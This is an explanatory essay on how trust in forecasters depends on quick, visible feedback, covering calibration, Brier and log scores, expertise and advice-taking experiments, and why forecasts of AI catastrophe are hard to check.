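# Trust in forecasts, the speed of feedback, and claims about AI risk

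## What it means to trust a forecast, and what the claim about feedback says

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, often with a probability attached. Most people who use forecasts cannot run a weather model or estimate next year's inflation themselves, so they have to decide which forecasters to trust. One idea is that people trust forecasters whose predictions are checked quickly and publicly, and doubt those whose predictions are checked late or never. This idea matters to the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI), where the gravest predictions concern events that may be decades away and would happen once, if at all.

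Suppose a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow afternoon, and a researcher gives some probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. The rain forecast has an exact meaning. According to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, it means there is a 40% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at any given point in the forecast area between noon and 6 p.m. By evening, a rain gauge can show whether that much fell.

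Forecasts of AI catastrophe reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, warned publicly that the technology might wipe out humanity. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing questions about "p(doom)", the AI industry's shorthand for such estimates. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited an "AI concerned" group and an "AI skeptic" group with strongly opposed views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Neither group can check its forecasts as quickly as a weather forecaster can.

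*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their skill, their interests and biases, and their track records. A listener can judge the meteorologist by track record, but has to judge the AI forecasters by the other four kinds of evidence, each of which has a weakness. The arguments contain premises that only specialists can assess. Experts who agree may have taken the view from one another. A degree in computer science certifies knowledge of computers, which is different from skill in predicting how they will affect the world. People on both sides may have careers or money at stake.

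The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes being that listener in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it".

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust in a forecaster is willingness to rely on the forecaster's word. Researchers measure it with surveys or by observing whether people act on a forecast, such as by leaving the coast after a hurricane warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, because a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner without betraying them. They disagree about whether that factor is goodwill, self-interest or something else. Reliance alone is enough for discussing forecasts, but two of the encyclopedia's points still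 apply. First, trust is generally trust in someone to do a particular thing, so a person may trust a meteorologist about tomorrow's rain but not about sea levels in 2080. Second, reliance doesn't require certainty. Someone who packs an umbrella because the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain is relying on the meteorologist while expecting, on balance, a dry day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, past some threshold, the more we monitor people, the less we trust them. On that view, checks would replace trust instead of building it. This is less of a problem for forecasts, because a listener can check them only after the event. Someone who has compared yesterday's forecast with yesterday's weather still has to trust today's forecast.

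Trust in a forecaster is warranted when it matches the forecaster's accuracy. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a paper on trust and AI ethics, notes that people in general may distrust someone trustworthy or trust someone who isn't. With forecasts, someone who trusts too much might put their savings into a bad stock tip, and a family that trusts too little might stay home before a flood that a good forecaster predicted.

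A match can also come about by luck. A town might trust an excellent forecaster because of a pleasant voice, and it would then keep trusting the forecaster even if the forecasts became worthless. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rules out such cases with a causal test for trust in AI models, under which trust is warranted only if a change in the model's trustworthiness could change the trust. This test is stricter than requiring a match, but it helps explain why feedback might matter. When listeners see forecasts succeed and fail, the forecaster's accuracy can affect their trust.

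### Speed and visibility

Resolution is the moment when the outcome is known and someone can mark a forecast right or wrong. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and its resolution, and it is easy to lose track of. For example, Hubinger's "within the next decade", written in September 2026, has a horizon of ten years, but a few lines later Shendruk gives the date as 2030. Feedback speed is how soon and how often all of a forecaster's predictions resolve. Visibility is how easily a lay person can see the outcome and compare it with the forecast.

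Fast feedback is often highly visible, as it is for rain forecasts, but not always. A bond trader's forecasts may resolve within hours, many times a week, but almost nobody sees the results except the trader's employer, who sees them in the profit figures.

Feedback on eclipse forecasts is very visible, but it can be slow. On 12 August 2026 millions of people in Spain watched the country's first total solar eclipse in more than a century, according to ABC News' *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026). The astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer had listed it 139 years earlier, in 1887. His tables cover every solar eclipse up to the year 2161, although the paths on his maps are often wrong by hundreds of miles, according to Espenak and Meeus's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* (2006). How quickly feedback comes depends on where the observer is. Espenak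 and Meeus count 11,898 solar eclipses in 5,000 years, more than two a year, and an astronomer can check each of them, but a person who never leaves one town may wait a lifetime for a total one.

Goldman uses an eclipse to show how novices can judge experts. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly makes statements that novices cannot assess at the time but that later turn out to be true, the novices can infer that the person has expertise without acquiring any themselves.

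Whether people can see that a forecast was right also depends on what they take it to mean. The National Weather Service warns that a 40% chance of rain does not mean rain over 40% of the area or for 40% of the afternoon. Someone who reads it either way will check the weather against a forecast that the Service did not make.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are hard even to resolve, because a judge can mark them on time only if no catastrophe has happened. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) first considers a definition that covers only extinction, then rejects it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, according to a forum comment by Jhrosenberg, one of its authors, the term covered extinction and also an "unrecoverable collapse", defined as world output below $1 trillion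 a year, or a population below 1 million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. Suppose a judge tries to mark the forecasts at the end of the century. If people are numerous and reasonably prosperous, the judge can record that no catastrophe happened. If they are few and destitute, the judge must wait a million years to see whether the collapse lasts. If humans are extinct, nobody is left to mark the forecasts.

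### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to judge even when the outcome is clear. If a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and the afternoon stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound. Forecasts are therefore usually judged in groups, by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls forecasters well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which they assign a 30% probability happen in the long run. Dawid adds that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. A forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be dry.

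The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the days apart. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge", that is, to announce something other than what they believed because it scored better. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x* (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over *n* forecasts:

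Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. Here is an invented week:

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 30% | dry | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 60% | rain | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Thursday | 10% | dry | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
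| Friday | 70% | dry | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 0.79, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.158. A neighbour who says 50% every day scores 0.25. Another says 40% every day and is perfectly calibrated for the week, since it rained on two days out of five, but still scores 0.24. A third turns the meteorologist's forecasts into certainties, predicting rain on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and dry weather on the other days. This neighbour is right four times out of five, but the miss on Friday adds a full point to the total, so the score is 0.20, worse than the meteorologist's.

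The score penalizes false certainty by design. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p*. The forecaster should then expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so honesty gives the best expected score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the squared error for "rain" and again for "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice the modern ones. On that scale, the ten rain forecasts in Brier's example score 0.19, while saying 30% every time scores 0.42.

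An alternative is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. The meteorologist's week averages −0.48 in natural logarithms, against −0.69 for the neighbour who always says 50%. The log score penalises extreme confidence much more heavily. If an event the forecaster called impossible happens even once, the score falls to minus infinity.

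A track record is the scored history of a forecaster's resolved predictions. Unresolved predictions add nothing to it, however many a person has made.

### The claim and the argument

The claim about feedback has a descriptive form and a normative form. The descriptive claim is that people do trust forecasters more when their forecasts are checked quickly and visibly, which surveys and observed behaviour can test. The normative claim is that people should trust such forecasters more, which depends on whether checked forecasters are more accurate, or at least whether listeners have better grounds for thinking so. People's trust might not match what is warranted. They might trust a forecaster with a perfect record on easy questions, or fail to trust one with a good record on hard ones. When a forecaster has no record, listeners don't know whether the forecaster is good or bad, so they have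 as much reason to be cautious about one who reassures as about one who warns.

Applied to AI, the claim leads to an argument in four steps:

1. Public trust in forecasters rises with the speed and visibility of checking.
2. Without checks, trust follows other cues, such as the speaker's confidence and the listener's politics.
3. Nobody can check the gravest claims about AI risk before the decisions that those claims bear on.
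4. So trust in those claims will match accuracy poorly, unless something replaces the checks.

Step 1 has some intuitive support, since checks let forecasters learn and let listeners identify bad forecasters. But it concerns how much people trust forecasters, while the conclusion concerns how well that trust matches the forecasters' reliability. Quick checks should lower trust in a poor forecaster, so Step 1 can hold only where forecasters are good enough to keep people's trust when checked, or where people trust them more simply for being open to checks. People also may not want the checks. Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) points out that clearly tracking leaders' forecasts can threaten the support they gain by seeming impressive, and that the backers of a large project often need yes-men more than accurate feedback.

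Critics of p(doom) have made a complaint similar to step 2. Shendruk writes that the 10% figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks mockingly why one should not "just make up a number". A flat assurance that AI is harmless can gain authority from a confident tone in the same way, and nobody has scored it either. Step 2 does not establish on its own that trust will be misplaced. The argument also needs the premise that the cues people follow are poor guides to accuracy, and some cues are better than others. Goldman thinks a novice can learn a little from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, and more from agreement among experts who reached their views independently.

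The timing problem in step 3 is hard to avoid. Gowers mentions an international treaty to slow AI development as the sort of measure likely to have a large effect on safety in the short term, and governments would have to agree on it long before 2100. Even waiting until then might not tell us much about which forecast was better. If the century ends without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 on the question and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0.

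Long-term predictions are also difficult to reward when their evaluation is so far away, according to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a firm that asks an employee for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter, and pays the employee only if it survives. The employee does best to answer zero, whatever the true probability. Someone forecasting human extinction is in a similar position, because they can get credit for accuracy only if extinction doesn't happen. A forecaster who wants attention now may instead have a motive to give a high number.

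Step 3 covers only the gravest claims. Many predictions about AI resolve within months, and some of them may serve as proxy questions, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change one's view of a distant outcome. Proxy questions are one candidate for the "something" in step 4. Even if no substitute works, the argument does not establish whether the public trusts the warnings too much or too little, or whether it trusts the reassurances too much or too little.

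## Why quick and visible checks could build trust

Quick and visible checks could raise trust in forecasters by helping them improve, by helping listeners pick out the good ones, and by making exaggeration risky. Forecasters can improve in private if they get their results soon. The other two effects also require listeners to see the results.

### Practice with feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), asks when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. The two expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and needed no other. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

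Kahneman and Klein ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Some nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions and could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders get feedback just as fast, but Kahneman and Klein doubt that there is much to learn from it, because any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have moved the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. The outcome doesn't have to be certain, since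 good poker players lose plenty of hands and still improve with practice.

Quick, visible feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), his example of a kind environment is the meteorologist's. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and his predictions kept coming true.

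Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his two lists of occupations:

| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly |
|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, grain inspectors, and judges of livestock and soil | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

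Shanteau found several features in the fields with good experts, including good feedback, predictable outcomes, ample experience and stable subject matter. These features tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from Shanteau's lists how much feedback contributes by itself.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal for experts. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Kahneman saw a danger that financiers and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones, may carry confidence from the tasks they have mastered to those they haven't. AI researchers could easily do the same. They may find out within days whether a training method works, but that gives them no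 practice at predicting what AI will do to society in thirty years, whether their predictions are pessimistic or optimistic.

Even people who learn the outcomes of their predictions may not get better at predicting. Lawyers find out how their cases end, but often long after they first assess them. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. They were overconfident overall, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fall short didn't improve their calibration.

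If experience builds skill only through feedback, veterans in a field without it should forecast no better than newcomers, though they may feel more certain. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better at long range than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the unpredictability of political events than to the lack of feedback. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are right, quicker checks would have shown those experts their failures without making their long-range forecasts more accurate.

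Statistical formulas sometimes do better than people where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas beat human judges in 63 of the studies, tied in 65 and lost in 8. But building such a formula requires many similar cases and a measurable outcome, and a field with no feedback has neither.

### Telling good forecasters from bad

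A forecaster's skill can grow without anyone else noticing. For it to affect trust, listeners need some way to recognize it. But checking an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right answers, and novices don't know them.

The eclipse example in Goldman's *Experts* solves the puzzle because anyone can check the prediction on the day. The wait is shorter when a mechanic says a new part will fix a car. The owner can't judge the diagnosis, but can see whether the car starts. Goldman adds that many such successes are hard to explain by luck. For example, a doctor who cures a patient has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands. Guesses are right much more often on yes-or-no questions, so a record of those answers has to be longer before it proves much.

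Few people ever check an expert in this way, and jurors cannot look up the records of trial witnesses. But Goldman argues that a few verified experts can support trust in many others, because they can train newcomers and vouch for colleagues. Credentials and professional opinion then depend indirectly on somebody's track record. In a field where nobody has a track record, a credential shows only that one unverified expert approved of another.

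Agreement among experts loses much of its value for a similar reason, which Goldman shows with Bayes' rule. Suppose that expert *X* endorses a hypothesis *H*. A listener should multiply the odds on *H* by this ratio:

P(*X* endorses *H* | *H* is true) / P(*X* endorses *H* | *H* is false)

If expert *Y* then agrees, the listener should multiply the odds again, by a ratio that takes *X*'s view into account:

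P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* endorses it and *H* is true) / P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* endorses it and *H* is false)

Suppose the odds that *H* is true start at 1 to 1, and *X* endorses true hypotheses 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. *X*'s endorsement moves the odds to 2 to 1. If *Y* endorses hypotheses at the same rates and works independently, *Y*'s agreement moves them to 4 to 1. But if *Y* goes along with *X* 90% of the time whether *H* is true or not, the ratio for *Y*'s agreement is 0.9/0.9, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 even if a hundred experts like *Y* agree. Past results could help a listener estimate these percentages. Without such results, it is hard to know whether *Y* would have caught a mistake by *X*.

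People can learn whom to trust when they see results, which is the starting point of *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter that reviews the research. When they cannot see results, they may still notice how often an adviser agrees with them, but agreement is a useful guide only if their own judgment is good. *Trusting Judgements* (2015), a book about getting the best out of experts, warns that for hard judgments in unpredictable environments, people trying to identify the best judge might often do as well by choosing at random.

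If trust depends on this kind of sorting, then in a field with no feedback, people's trust in forecasters should have little to do with accuracy. That trust could be low or high, because listeners might be wary of everyone or rely heavily on whoever seems impressive.

### The price of exaggeration

Forecasters who expect someone to check their claims have a reason not to overstate them. That reason matters only if audiences punish overstatement when they discover it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports two experiments that tested whether audiences do.

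In one experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After making a first estimate, each participant got advice from a fictional adviser, who gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence. The participant could then revise the estimate. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Half of each kind were right about all of the first five photographs, and half were wrong about all five. Participants saw the true weight each time, and a better estimate improved their chance of winning $100.

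Participants rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones when the advisers were right (an average of 4.00 versus 3.67), but less credible when they were wrong (2.23 versus 2.84). They moved their estimates 84% of the way toward the advice if their adviser was accurate and 54% if not, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

The other experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned for free how accurate its adviser was, another group never learned, and a third could find out by paying a lottery ticket for each photograph. Here is how far participants moved toward the advice on average, where 1 means adopting it completely:

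| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (not a significant difference) | 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if not |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant effect |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 if accurate, 0.79 if not) |

Without feedback, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. People rated a confident adviser with an unknown record as less credible than a confident adviser they knew to be accurate (3.54 against 4.41), but followed the advice just as closely, so a survey about trust would not have shown that the two had equal influence.

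Following the confident adviser may have been reasonable. Sah and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt, confidence often went with accuracy. They deliberately removed that link in their own experiments. The advisers' claims were also in writing and about a subject on which few people have strong opinions, so the experiments cannot show how much politics or personal loyalty would reduce the punishment.

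People judge witnesses in court in a similar way. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either sure or unsure, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when a theft suspect had left. Readers found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when there was no error, and less credible when there was one. A prosecution witness who made the error but had admitted being unsure was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made no error.

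That result would be weak on its own, because each version had only about a dozen readers, but other experiments support it. In Tenney's second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they preferred the unsure one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses and again found that whom people believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone. The free-feedback results of Sah and colleagues extend the finding to numerical advice, though they share an author with the witness studies.

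Forecasters might still be tempted to exaggerate if audiences disliked honest uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people dislike it in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, forecast the outcome, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. Most chose an adviser who included uncertainty over one who offered certainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that they disliked a "probably" from someone who otherwise seemed confident.

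Gaertig and Simmons (2023) followed this up by testing advice that included a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of their studies, participants gave the adviser's forecast more weight relative to their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always significant. Rude (2023), in a talk on forecasting and expertise, listed three studies suggesting that overprecise predictions make experts more credible and eight suggesting that ranges help or do no harm. On balance, a forecaster who firmly says "70%" probably loses little trust by not saying "certainly".

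All these experiments studied the audience. The experimenters invented the advisers and witnesses, so the results can't show whether real forecasters restrain themselves. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied real people on both sides. Leaders in a joint venture knew more than their followers about the likely returns and could advise them to invest. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. Leaders sometimes held back advice that might have made them money, to keep their credibility.

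Economic theory suggests that the fear of being wrong can also make forecasters less honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed, and whose audience compares each report with what happens. They find that the expert typically does not want to report the evidence truthfully. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 90% chance of a dry day, and a forecaster has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Today it points to rain. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain is now

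(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

If new evidence raises the chance of rain to only 21%, a forecaster who must say either "rain" or "dry", and wants to be right, will say "dry", and the audience won't hear about the evidence. If the chance had been 50% before, the same evidence would have raised it to 70%, and the forecaster would have said "rain". Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best answer in the first case is 21%, but few listeners score forecasts this way.

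In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. But many also told the truth when it wasn't in their interest, and the people judging them overreacted to whether each report turned out right. Checks may therefore discourage unpopular warnings along with wild ones, though less than the theory implies.

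Without quick and visible checks, speakers would probably face no penalty for exaggerating. Confident speakers would then be likely to gain influence whether or not they are right, and whether they warn or reassure.

### When people ignore the record

Sorting and restraint both fail if people ignore records, and there is evidence that they often do. In *How Expert Are the Experts?*, Armstrong (1981) complained that businesses paid economists and stock analysts generously for forecasts even though dozens of studies indicated that the money was poorly spent. According to *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Shanteau suggested in 1988 that "experts" may not need a proven record if they project the right image. Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the photograph experiments, had earlier found that people prefer confident advice so strongly that they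 will forgive a poor record, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Moore argued that competition between advisers could then push them to exaggerate more and more.

A 2004 experiment by Paul Price and Eric Stone, described by Sah and colleagues, is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback corrects this. Two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. They always agreed on the direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one was overconfident, with stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Participants saw the results and still preferred the overconfident adviser.

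Sah and colleagues suggest that these participants had little reason to pay attention, since they made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake. They also point out that whenever a stock rose, which happened on three trials out of four, the adviser who had said 80% looked more accurate than the one who had said 65%. The participants may have been tracking the advisers' accuracy but giving too little weight to the misses.

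The photograph experiments make the objection more precise. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, participants bought it only 22% of the times they could. That may have been sensible, because each photograph could earn them two tickets at most. But 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with only 35% of those with a confident one, which is harder to explain because a confident adviser could mislead them just as badly. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Confidence made no difference among those who did buy it, although people who choose to pay for feedback may be more careful to begin with.

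The experiments suggest that people use a forecaster's record when it is in front of them and takes no effort to check, but mostly don't go looking for one. A weather forecaster, whose audience only has to look out of the window, should then gain more trust from being right than a forecaster whose scores appear in a technical journal. If people ignored records altogether, which fits the experiments less well, fields with constant feedback would be trusted no more than fields with none, except where their forecasts were more useful.

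## How many checked forecasts it takes to know who is good

A listener who looks up a forecaster's record still has to decide whether it is long enough to distinguish skill from luck. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how many checked forecasts that takes. Feedback speed matters so much because it determines how soon that many forecasts can be checked.

### Sixteen forecasts

Take an invented case in which every event has a true chance of either 80% or 20%. A skilled forecaster can tell which and says so. An unskilled one says 50% every time. A listener starts with even odds on which of them is describing the events correctly, and updates after each result. When the outcome that the skilled forecaster thought likelier happens, the odds in that forecaster's favour are multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. When it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The first happens 80% of the time,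 so the average gain per forecast, in natural logarithms, is

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

The same figure, 0.193 nats, is the entropy of a coin toss (ln 2, or 0.693 nats) minus the entropy of an 80% chance (0.500 nats), which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true chance. It is also the expected gap between the two forecasters' log scores on each forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.00 nats, so reaching them takes about 16 forecasts (3.00/0.193).

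*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) connects this gap to gambling. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and can bet on it at even money. The best long-run strategy is to stake 60% of the bank on heads at every toss, so a win multiplies the bank by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4. The bank grows just as the listener's odds do, and would typically be 20 times larger after about 16 tosses.

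It takes 16 days to check 16 forecasts if one resolves every day, four years if one resolves every quarter, and 16 years if one resolves every year. With daily weather forecasts, a newcomer to a town could identify the skilled forecaster within a month.

The listener will often need more than 16 forecasts, because 16 is only an average. The skilled forecaster needs at least 13 hits out of 16 to reach odds of 20 to 1, and has about a 60% chance of getting them. With 12 hits, the odds are only 7 to 1. For a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1, the listener needs to check about 50 forecasts.

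### When both forecasters are good

Someone who always says 50% is an easy rival to beat. In the example, the skilled forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the unskilled one's is 0.25, a lead of 0.09. Leads among serious forecasters are usually much smaller. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out how many forecasts an AI system would need to show that it was better than a prediction market, where traders bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. They assumed that the system's forecasts differed from the market's by 15 percentage points and that the events were as likely as not. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead, using a test that would wrongly find one 5% of the time, the number is roughly

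*n* ≈ 0.139 / (lead in Brier score)²

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of forecasts. Here is how long the wait would be at different feedback speeds:

| What the listener wants to establish | Forecasts | One a day | One a quarter | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecaster against constant 50%, average case | 16 | 16 days | 4 years | 16 years |
| The same, with a 95% chance of success | about 50 | 7 weeks | 12 years | 50 years |
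| A lead of 0.02 | about 350 | 1 year | 87 years | 350 years |
| A lead of 0.01 | about 1,400 | 4 years | 350 years | 1,400 years |

These figures also assume that the questions are independent. Forecasts for the fifty American states on one election night may all fail for the same reason, such as a polling error, so they count as far fewer than fifty independent forecasts.

The mathematics department at York holds a contest in which members give the probability of a win, draw or loss in each match of the football World Cup. MacKay won in 2010 with a scoring lead of 0.002 over 64 matches. The runner-up, the head of department, had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a lead of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so MacKay had probably been lucky.

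Finding the best forecaster in a large group is harder than telling which of two is better. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 yes-or-no questions. About three times out of four, a contestant whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one whose probabilities were typically off by 15. But when 300 contestants had typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers, so they got nearly the same score. A few of the many who were slightly worse scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred.

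The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, and Aldous notes that real contestants, who read the same news, tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the public often first hears of a forecaster after one striking success, which is weak evidence of skill if hundreds of people were making predictions. A second good record, on new questions, would be much stronger evidence.

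Recent contests between people and AI systems show how much the size of the lead matters. In the last quarter of 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with the best AI system on 96 shared questions. The professionals did better, but *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports that their lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.079, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time). Two quarters later, their lead was more than twice as large, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.00001.

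AI systems have since improved, and they can build a record quickly by answering hundreds of questions at once. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, gives a new system a preliminary ranking once 225 of its forecasts have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. That comparison requires some extrapolation because the superforecasters last took part in 2024.

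Sometimes it matters little if a record cannot separate two forecasters. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares the probabilities two experts gave to what happened. If one expert knows the true chances and the other is uninformed, either the test identifies the informed one or their forecasts are close. When two forecasts of tomorrow's rain are that close, a listener can safely follow either. For a catastrophe, forecasts of 1% and one in a million are also less than a percentage point apart, but they could justify very different precautions.

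### Why calibration proves little

Forecasters often present good calibration as proof of skill. But someone who knows only how often it rains can be calibrated by quoting that frequency every day, as Dawid pointed out. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use an example in which it rains every other day. Here are their two main forecasters, along with a third that they mention in passing:

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score |
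|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the sum of the two columns before it. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often rain followed it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes were among days with the same forecast, so lower is better. The third forecaster is badly calibrated but perfectly separates rainy days from dry ones, and so has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated second forecaster.

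Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can be sure of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

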